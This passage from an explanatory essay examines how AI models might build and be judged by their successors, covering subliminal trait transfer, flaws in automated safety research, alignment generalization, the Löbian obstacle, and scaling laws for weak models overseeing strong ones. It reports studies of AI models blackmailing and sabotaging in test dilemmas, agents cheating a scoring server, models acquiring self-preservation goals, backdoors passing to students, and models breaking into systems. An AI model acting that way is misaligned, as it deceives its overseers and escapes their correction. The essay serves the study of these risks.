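In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the cat much more often than it did before training.

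The usual explanation is that the two models started out the same. Training the teacher to love cats changes its weights, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Training a student with the same original weights to produce those numbers shifts its weights in a similar direction, which moves it towards loving cats too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists as a condition that the teacher and student share a base model, the network produced by the first, general stage of training.

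Later experiments mostly support this condition but suggest it is not absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers prompted a Qwen model to love cats and had it generate a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

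*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition most thoroughly, using small models whose training histories are public. For each pairing of teacher and student, the table gives the share of students that came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students.

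| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median rise (percentage points) | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared origin, but it is usually far weaker. A developer that trains each new model from scratch should face less risk than one that builds several releases on the same base model, though the rare large rises still give it reason for caution. Tang and colleagues also found more consistent transfer, with less training, when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. AI developers increasingly use this method.

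Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen when training a real successor. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though only in a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

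A preference for cats is also very different from a mistaken goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most of these studies can't tell whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or has only become more likely to mention the animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) is more worrying because it concerns abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). In one experiment, a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but a student with a different base model did not.

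If an inspector deleted every mention of repayment from the training data in the example, the belief might therefore still reach a successor with the same base model. This kind of transfer has no obvious equivalent in people. A new director may adopt her predecessor's opinions from his memos, but she won't pick up his liking for cats by reading his financial accounts.

### Errors in automated safety research

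The builder's tests are a separate weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) imagine a chain of agents in which each one helps people work out whether the next is safe. Every round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. They argue that this assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

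Developers can't measure alignment directly, because they can't safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to do serious harm to see whether it does. Instead they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it indicates whether the powerful AI is aligned. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and that mistakes will be harder to find in an agent's research than in a person's.

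One reason is that training on human approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents will also produce far more research than anyone can read carefully, and some of it may depend on ideas that people can't follow. Finally, agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.

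These shared mistakes matter most when someone combines many results. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new agent is scheming, and it passes ten studies. An honest agent would always pass each study, while a scheming one would pass each half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how agents work. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and a schemer would pass every study if it were, the chance of scheming is about 9%, even though nobody made a mistake in any single study. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example with ten papers.

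At present, people choose most of the measures, and agents try to improve their scores on them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design measures too, and a flaw in one would then affect all the research that relies on it. This is the same problem as the answer key in the charity example, on a larger scale. Pu and colleagues cite a self-improving system that scored higher on the tests used to accept changes, while its answers became less correct by an outside standard.

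Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In a chain of models, the release of a misaligned AI might be what exposes a mistake.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Developers could automate that part first, checking the results with experiments or formal proofs, and then use it to find better ways of checking the rest. But he concedes that a person's research is easier to judge in one respect, because we often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying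 to get the right answer. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A board has this kind of evidence when it appoints a director its members have known for years.

The two positions overlap, since Bowkis and colleagues also want to train agents on tasks that people can check. The positions differ on how much of the remaining work people will ever be able to check. In the charity example, it would be easy to check whether the successor follows the lending rules, but much harder to check whether the rules help farmers.

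A misaligned builder, unlike the honest one assumed so far, could use the same control over data, rewards and tests to give its successor aims that people would reject, and could write tests that don't check for them. A corrupt director has a harder task, because she has to find someone who shares her aims, get the board to appoint him and hope he doesn't change his mind once he has the job. A misaligned builder that writes the training data openly would hardly need subliminal learning, which would be an awkward tool anyway because Nief and colleagues found it so unreliable.

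### Successors without private interests

The argument for building a successor is that human successors also want things for themselves, as the lawsuit against the National Rifle Association's executives showed. A model has no family to support and no use for money. If its builder can decide what it wants, it could want only to carry out the mission, and nobody would have to pay it to be loyal.

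Economists study the human version of this problem with principal-agent theory. A principal pays an agent to do something, but the agent usually knows things the principal doesn't and has different goals. As a result, either the work is worse than it should be or the agent receives more than was needed to get it done. Economists call this extra gain an agency rent.

The economist Robin Hanson applied this theory to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to a scenario by Paul Christiano. In the scenario, influence-seeking AI systems learn to satisfy every standard people set for them, until people could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. Hanson objected that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency failures.

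Critics replied that the literature does not cover the case. Its models rarely include an agent more intelligent than the principal, and slight changes in their assumptions tend to change their conclusions. Agency rents also measure only part of what could go wrong if AI systems took control. Human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it, and the losses stay moderate largely because courts and competitors limit them. Hanson's objection therefore holds only if something limits AI agents as well. The critics still thought the theory could help, for example, to estimate how much wealth and influence AI agents might accumulate through agency rents.

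Principal-agent theory is also hard to apply to a successor that someone has built, because it normally takes the agent's wishes as given and is used to find a contract that makes the agent behave well anyway. The board of a charity for farmers has to work this way, since it can offer a director a bonus but can't make him care about farmers. A builder tries to change what the successor wants. If this works, the conflict of interest disappears, but if it fails, the successor may want things that nobody foresaw and may not respond to a bonus.

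*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents can have private interests. It cites recent evidence that agents based on language models acquire their own goals, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive people or other agents. It applies principal-agent theory to AIs that delegate to other AIs as well as to people who delegate to AIs. On this view, an AI that builds its successor can't assume the successor will be loyal just because it has no salary or career.

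### How well alignment training generalizes

The case for building successors therefore depends on whether builders get the ones they intend. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took actions like these 22% of the time.

They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model made the right decision, but the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data. However, the model did no better in separate audits that resembled the training less closely, so the training had mostly made the test less useful as a warning.

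Training on advice to users with ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an older version of the audits. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In similar experiments, the improvement lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right is more effective than only showing it the action.

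The same experiments include a small example of a checker that shares its builder's weakness. The researchers also tried choosing training examples with a preference model, an AI that scores answers by how desirable they are, but the results were even worse than with the simpler filter. They think this was because the preference model, like Claude at the time, judged good behaviour poorly in such situations. But AI help could also be very valuable. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%.

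Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs became less aligned in situations close to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. On realistic tests of chat and agent work, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the benefit of such documents lasts, but the two companies used different models and documents. It is too early to say which result is more typical.

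Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can have different values if they were trained earlier on different texts about how they are supposed to behave. A predecessor that exactly repeats the last stage of its own training may therefore still produce a successor with different values.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher who studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is also becoming harder to detect, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of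 such severe misalignment.

The best evidence for automated builders comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Claude agents looked for ways to train ten common faults, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The methods also worked on tests Anthropic had withheld from the agents, and on models more than four times as large. But perfect scores on these tests would not guarantee good aims, and the break-ins happened in models that had passed through Anthropic's ordinary checks.

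Builders can change how a successor behaves, sometimes greatly, but they don't reliably get the character they intend. This weakens the case for building, since a successor might have aims that neither its predecessor nor the developer wanted. It also makes deliberate corruption harder, because a misaligned builder's efforts may generalize just as poorly as an honest one's. This unreliability has less effect on the copying of flaws, which doesn't require intent, as when the builder of the charity's lending model passed on a mistake without meaning to.

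### Reasons for an AI not to build a successor

An AI with its own aims also faces the alignment problem. Carlsmith remarks that AIs that had escaped human control would probably have to solve it for themselves eventually. If such an AI can't make a more capable successor share its aims, the successor may replace it and pursue something else, which gives the AI a reason not to build one. An AI that wants only what people want has the same reason.

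Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gives a value of 1 to a future with a faithful successor, 0 to one with an unfaithful successor, and 0.6 to carrying on with the work itself. It should then build a successor only if the chance that the successor will be faithful is above 60%. Alignment training often generalizes poorly, so a careful AI might well decide to wait.

A charity director is in a weaker position than a model because she has to retire some day, and refusing to prepare a successor only leaves the choice to others. A model doesn't age, so it could in principle continue indefinitely while it looked for a better method. It could also build its successor from a copy of itself, since traits seem to pass most easily between models with the same base, though this would also preserve its faults.

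Competition can override the AI's reason to wait. Suppose that if the AI refuses to build a successor, there is a 50% chance that a rival will build one with other aims. That outcome is also worth 0, and building first would prevent it. Refusing is now worth only 0.3, so the AI should build if its chance of success is above 30%. It would accept up to a 70% risk of losing everything it cares about. A company might release a model it would rather have tested for another year for much the same reason.

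Whether an AI refuses also depends on how skilled it thinks it is. Bowkis and colleagues' argument suggests that even an honest agent could be confident and wrong about its skill. Even if an AI refuses, its developer could train it to be more cooperative or give the job to another model. Suppose a developer has five models, none of which can align a successor, and each has an independent 20% chance of believing that it can. There is a 67% chance that at least one will agree to try.

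## Successors more capable than those who judge them

If one of those overconfident models goes ahead, somebody has to judge the successor it builds. How hard this is depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between a successor and its judges. In most organizations the gap is small. A charity's board usually includes people who have run organizations, so they can follow a candidate's plans and notice if the budget makes no sense. Former colleagues know how the candidate behaves under pressure. Companies also have rivals, who will take their customers if a new leader makes bad decisions. An AI successor might do things that neither its human judges nor the older model that built it can follow at all.

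### Trustees who appoint a surgeon

Some boards already appoint people whose work they don't understand. A hospital's trustees, for example, may have to choose a chief surgeon even though they couldn't tell a good operation from a bad one by watching. They can look at the candidates' results instead. If surgeons elsewhere lose 2% of their patients in a certain operation, a candidate who has performed it 600 times should have lost about 12, and 30 deaths would call for an explanation. The trustees can ask surgeons from other hospitals whether that explanation is sound. They can also rely on the law, since a surgeon needs a licence and patients can sue.

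Each of these would help an AI's judges less. Other AI models may share the successor's blind spots, and the law applies only to the company that runs it. The successor's record is also harder to judge because, while a patient's death is soon obvious to anyone, a mistake in building the next model might not show for several generations.

Even a clean record would prove less than it seems to. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows for up to about 3,000 failures over a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way at work as in tests. This assumption is safer for a surgeon who has operated carefully on 600 patients than for a model, because a scheming model could behave well for a while in order to cause harm later, and newer models often notice when they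 are being tested.

The most important difference is that the surgeon is far ahead of the trustees only in surgery. The trustees know as much as she does about people and money, and would probably notice if she kept avoiding questions about a death. A successor model that is also better than its judges at arguing could convince them of an explanation whether or not it is true. In this respect, AI handoffs are riskier than the record of lay boards suggests.

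### Vingean reflection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied this problem in theory long before AI models could help build their successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call the problem Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A self-improving agent has to reason about successors more intelligent than itself. It can't predict their actions in detail, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as they are. It therefore needs a more abstract reason to trust them.

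The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were able to judge a player stronger than themselves. They did not know which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. *Vingean reflection* points out that this gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win and would do so effectively. However, they had designed the search themselves. A language model's aims emerge from training, so its developers have much weaker grounds for such a belief.

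The usual theory of rational choice is little help here. It describes an agent that works out the expected result of every available action and picks the best. The agent can't evaluate the action "build this successor" this way because it can't work out what the successor will do in every situation.

### The Löbian obstacle

Mathematical proof seems to offer a way around this, since a proof can cover cases that nobody has examined individually. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. They found that the most straightforward version of such an agent fails.

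Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have a proof in T for every action it takes. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove, for every action:

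if T proves that the action is safe, then the action is safe.

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that it can prove anyway.

1. Construct a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S". Gödel had shown how to build sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can check its own proofs. Put together with L, this gives a proof of S.
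3. T can reproduce the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
4. With the initial assumption, T can shorten this to "if T proves L, then S".
5. But this sentence is L. So T has proved L, and by step 2 it proves S as well.

If T could prove the agent's principle for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. The successor's proofs may all be sound, but the agent can't prove this within the system they share.

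A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T1 be T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. After seven handoffs, the current agent uses plain T and can't approve a successor that also uses T. Each agent would also have to accept fewer proofs than the one before, which is awkward for a chain meant to become more capable.

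*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists some repairs. One of them, Marcello's Waterfall, lets agents keep trusting their successors but leads to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox (*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, 2014). Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Each day it leaves the button alone because it trusts the next day's version of itself to press it. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Two other repairs, parametric polymorphism and a modified waterfall, avoid this. A chain of AI models might still postpone the hardest safety problems for a similar reason, if each model expects a more capable successor to solve them.

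The obstacle also affects only blanket approval in advance. A predecessor that stays in place and checks each proof before the successor acts doesn't have to trust the successor's future proofs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a related rule, that a system may modify itself only if the modification comes with a proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so even a large capability gap would do little harm here. But someone would have to specify what the proof should establish, and nobody knows how to express "does not harm people" as a formula. The rule would also have to protect the checker, because changes to the way a system improves itself can invalidate earlier verification, as Pu and colleagues warn.

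All of this applies only loosely to trained networks, which don't wait for a proof before they act. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport followed this up with some first positive results in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that an earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not want to modify the later one when given the opportunity, and they prove that certain agents trust their future selves in this sense.

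The proofs need strong assumptions, though. In one, the agent chooses its whole plan at the start, so there is no later decision for it to trust. The other assumes that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues admit that the second proof relies too heavily on ruling out such cases, and that theorems of this kind are far from being usable as practical advice.

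### How often weaker models catch stronger ones

No theorem establishes how large a gap a judge can cope with, so developers have to find out by experiment. Scalable oversight is the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured it with four games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to get past another, the Guard.

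They gave each model a score for general ability, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots, and separate scores for its skill as Houdini and as Guard in each game. All of these are Elo scores, the kind chess players use. If the Houdini has a score of H in a game and the Guard has G, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. The researchers then fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability.

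| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
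| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps Guards, hardly affects Houdinis | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the weaker side achieved little in any of the games. The estimates get worse as the gap grows. However, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini in every game except Backdoor Code. If this continues, a 400-point gap will handicap the weaker side less when both models are very capable than when both are weak.

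These percentages come from the fitted lines, not from observed success rates, and they assume that the gap is divided into the best number of steps. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10% presumably depends on extending the lines well beyond the models in the experiment. More capable models wrote more faults that worked, but they did not hide them any better. The models were also deceiving only because they were instructed to, and a model that had its own goal of escaping might do better or worse. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped.

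Engels and colleagues also calculated when it helps to use several steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose general ability translates directly into skill at the game for both sides, and the Guard wins half the time against an equally capable Houdini. The Guard would catch a Houdini 400 points ahead 9% of the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 24% of the time, and both would succeed 6% of the time.

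If the game favours the Guard so strongly that it beats an equally capable Houdini 99% of the time, a single step to a Houdini 2,000 points ahead would succeed 0.1% of the time. Ten steps of 200 points would each succeed 97% of the time, and all ten would succeed 73% of the time. The case for many small steps therefore depends on judges having a large advantage over successors of equal ability. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but models from one lineage may well miss the same things.

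The risk builds up if a developer has to repeat this process regularly. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If each round has a 10% chance of failing for good, the half-life is between six and seven rounds. That would be about 46 years if the rounds were seven years apart, but only 13 months if they were two months apart.

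### Weak teachers and strong students

Oversight could also take the form of teaching. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, and the strong model outperformed its teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap between itself and a GPT-2-level teacher. The paper's explanation, worked out for much simpler models, is that a student with a limited number of examples cannot copy the teacher exactly, so it can learn what the teacher mostly gets right without learning all of its mistakes.

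In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, two researchers and a group of Claude agents tried to improve methods for training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and both had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The score was the share of the gap that the student closed between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach after training on correct answers. If those are 60% and 80%, for example, a student that gets 75% of the questions right has closed three quarters of the gap. The researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, shared their findings in a forum and submitted answers to a server that returned a score. They closed 97%.

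Some of the agents' ideas were fairly simple. One closed 75% of the gap by training the student on the half of the examples where the teacher's answers best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, two subjects the agents had not worked on. The second-best closed 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. Giving each agent a different starting point also helped, since without one they soon converged on similar ideas.

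In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They think the untrained model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes, and that a better way of eliciting them might have helped. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but it had closed 78% of the gap on the small models, while another had closed 97%. The more effective method may therefore never have been tried at production scale.

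A more basic reason not to read 97% as a forecast for AI handoffs is that the score depended on correct answers the researchers already had. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and they used this to improve their methods and sometimes to cheat. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. People who supervise a model more capable than themselves won't have an answer key for the questions that matter most, so they can't compute such a score or easily tell when an agent has cheated.

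*Trust Functions* (2026) adds that students with weak teachers still generally fall short of students that learn from correct answers. The shortfall is worst when conditions change and the teacher is confidently wrong. This is a serious weakness for AI handoffs, because a new and more capable model is likely to meet conditions its predecessor never faced. The paper proposes using a model's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's answers to trust.

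A later experiment came closer to a real handoff. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 fix alignment faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its normal alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score on alignment tests and a perfect score. The version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is good evidence that a somewhat weaker model can do much of the alignment work that tests can measure. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training, and such tests can miss serious faults.

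Developers also have to use these methods for them to matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight methods in production, and no research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI now produces. The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if it can't keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. Better tools can narrow this gap, but only if companies don't skip the checks to save time or money.

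### Passing on trust without control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the tiling agents, and Joshua Clymer, one of the researchers behind the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, have argued about whether a chain of AIs could get around the lack of an answer key. Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. Suppose a foundation believed in 2020 that human-level AI would arrive around 2050, and wanted an AI that would tell it if this belief was groundless. It could train the AI only on its own writings and judgements, and whenever it held an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges gave the prize to somebody reassuring. An AI trained on their verdicts would presumably learn to be reassuring too. Training can teach an AI to produce good answers when its judges recognize them, but these judges don't recognize them.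 Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have the same problem.

Clymer answered with the chain of small steps that starts from a three-month agent. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. The hope would be that the people with an IQ of 60 get honest reports and really run the government. Clymer agreed that control would not last through such a chain, but thought trust could if the first agent is trustworthy and each agent makes sure its successor is too.

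Medicine is a more favourable comparison than Yudkowsky's. A hospital's trustees can't examine a surgeon, but older surgeons can, and they in turn had to satisfy the surgeons before them. Trust has been passed on this way for generations, while surgery has become far better. But patients' deaths exposed bad methods that whole generations of surgeons had believed in, and judgements about whether a future AI is safe have no such regular test.

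Clymer suggests judging the first agent by how it changes its mind. People might not know whether its conclusions about alignment are right, but they could see whether it responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and it isn't scheming, it should reach conclusions about as good as theirs after a long period of work. This is sensible, and trustees might judge a surgeon in a similar way. But it only partly answers Yudkowsky, because judges who like reassuring conclusions may also find the reasoning behind them more reasonable. A developer could check for this bias with old questions whose answers are now known, but the question of whether the next model is safe has no known answer yet.

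Another participant objected that an agent could fail without deceiving anyone. A kind and well-behaved musician put in charge of a country's economy might ruin it, even if the kindness was real, because kind people don't necessarily know how to make difficult economic decisions. Clymer replied that developers must separately show that their models are as skilled as the best human experts. This again raises the question of who can judge that skill.

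### Deferring to AIs of limited ability

Successors would be easier to judge if the first ones were only a little more capable than their judges. Greenblatt of Redwood Research would hand over only to AIs slightly more capable than the job requires, and thinks they should probably be no more intelligent than top human experts. Such AIs could still make rapid progress because of their speed, and they would find it harder to seize power if they turned out to be misaligned. One of their first jobs would be to help decide whether anyone should build more capable AIs.

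Boards usually appoint the most capable candidate they can get. Greenblatt considers that a more capable AI might also be better at keeping its successors safe, in which case developers would have to weigh this benefit against the greater risk of scheming. But Greenblatt expects that, from a level not far above the minimum, more capability makes it harder to get an AI that honestly tries to do what people want on tasks they can't check. This is uncertain and would be hard to measure even at the time of the handoff.

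Trust and control can also vary by degrees. A developer could trust an AI completely with some tasks and restrict it closely on others, or keep restrictions that would stop a clumsy attempt at sabotage but not a very clever one. These arrangements would give people some experience of how the AI behaves when trusted before they depend on it for everything.

The advice is difficult to follow if an AI's abilities are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than skilled researchers at speeding up training code, while Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Greenblatt tentatively thinks the first AIs would not need to learn as well as top human experts do. If they did need to, they would probably be far ahead of people in most fields, because they can train on so much more data. By the time such an AI was barely good enough for the hardest part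 of the job, its judges might no longer be able to follow the rest of its work.

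## Safeguards open to AI developers but not to organizations

A developer that has doubts about a new model can restart the old one and ask it for advice, whereas a charity that has doubts about its new director can't consult a founder who has died. The developer can also run the new model through thousands of invented situations, examine the calculations inside it, and undo everything it has learned since the last check. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that tools like these would let an institution pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

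They think it more likely than not that such an institution could remove practically all the internal drift it wanted to remove. This is a claim about what is possible for an institution that has no serious rivals and has the time and resources for slow, wasteful methods. Its first AI also has to be aligned, because the same tools would preserve bad aims equally well. A company that releases a new model every two months can use these tools, but has much less time for each.

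### Leaders who die and models that don't

A developer never has to replace a model because of its old age. How much this matters depends on how much of the change in human institutions results from leaders' deaths.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession can change totalitarian states a great deal. In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China began moving towards a market economy under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's. He argues that totalitarian states have to keep up with freer ones, so they let future leaders learn about the outside world, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system. In a later post on Econlib (2010), Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on "half-hearted Communists" like Gorbachev, who were not ruthless enough to keep power. Another post on Econlib adds that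 revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so improvement is unlikely until the founding generation has died.

Anders Sandberg, who studied the long-term future at Oxford, used data on political leaders to estimate how long dictators would rule if they didn't age. The average rule lengthened by only about four years, from roughly twelve. According to Sandberg, few dictators die of natural causes, and most lose power to ambitious people in their own circle. Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an unageing Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia today, which Sandberg disputes.

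Sandberg and Caplan disagree about Stalin's prospects, but their positions are otherwise mostly compatible. Sandberg estimated how long leaders stay in power, while Caplan is concerned with how much changes when they leave. An average can also hide the cases Caplan fears. If 96 out of 100 dictators gained nothing from eternal youth and the other four each ruled for an extra century, the average gain would be four years.

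Caplan's evidence comes mainly from two countries. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) agrees that more reform-minded leaders succeeded Stalin and Mao, but disputes the usual account of how they won power. Ageing may also matter more now than in Sandberg's data. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

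A model doesn't age and can't be deposed in a palace coup, so a developer could in principle keep one model in charge and avoid further handoffs. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a group might prefer a permanent AI that shares most of its values over many generations of people who each pass those values on imperfectly. The earlier formula supports this if nobody corrects errors, since one handoff with an error of 3 does less damage than 20 handoffs with an error of 1 each, even if those errors are random and partly cancel. But developers replace their models because the new ones are more capable, and a company that stopped would soon fall behind its rivals. Death also removes bad leaders, and Caplan considers anything that solves the problem of succession the greatest technological danger because it would help a tyranny last.

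### Storing a model exactly

Bartlett's participants changed the folk tales every time they retold them. A computer can copy a file a million times without changing it, as long as something corrects the occasional hardware error. The simplest way to correct these errors is to keep several copies and take a majority vote.

Suppose a company keeps copies of a file in different places, compares them once a year, and replaces any part that disagrees with the majority. Each bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in each copy during the year. With one copy, the chance that a given bit is wrong after a year is 1%. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two of them have flipped:

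3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A developer can store several copies of a model and check them every year, resetting each bit to the value that most copies hold. If each bit in each copy independently has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, the chance that a given bit is reset to the wrong value is about 0.03% with three copies, one in 100,000 with five, and one in 80 million with nine. A model with 60 billion parameters takes up roughly a trillion bits. With 23 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a thousand years of annual checks is about 0.1%. Real storage is far more reliable than this, and error-correcting codes give the same protection in much less space.

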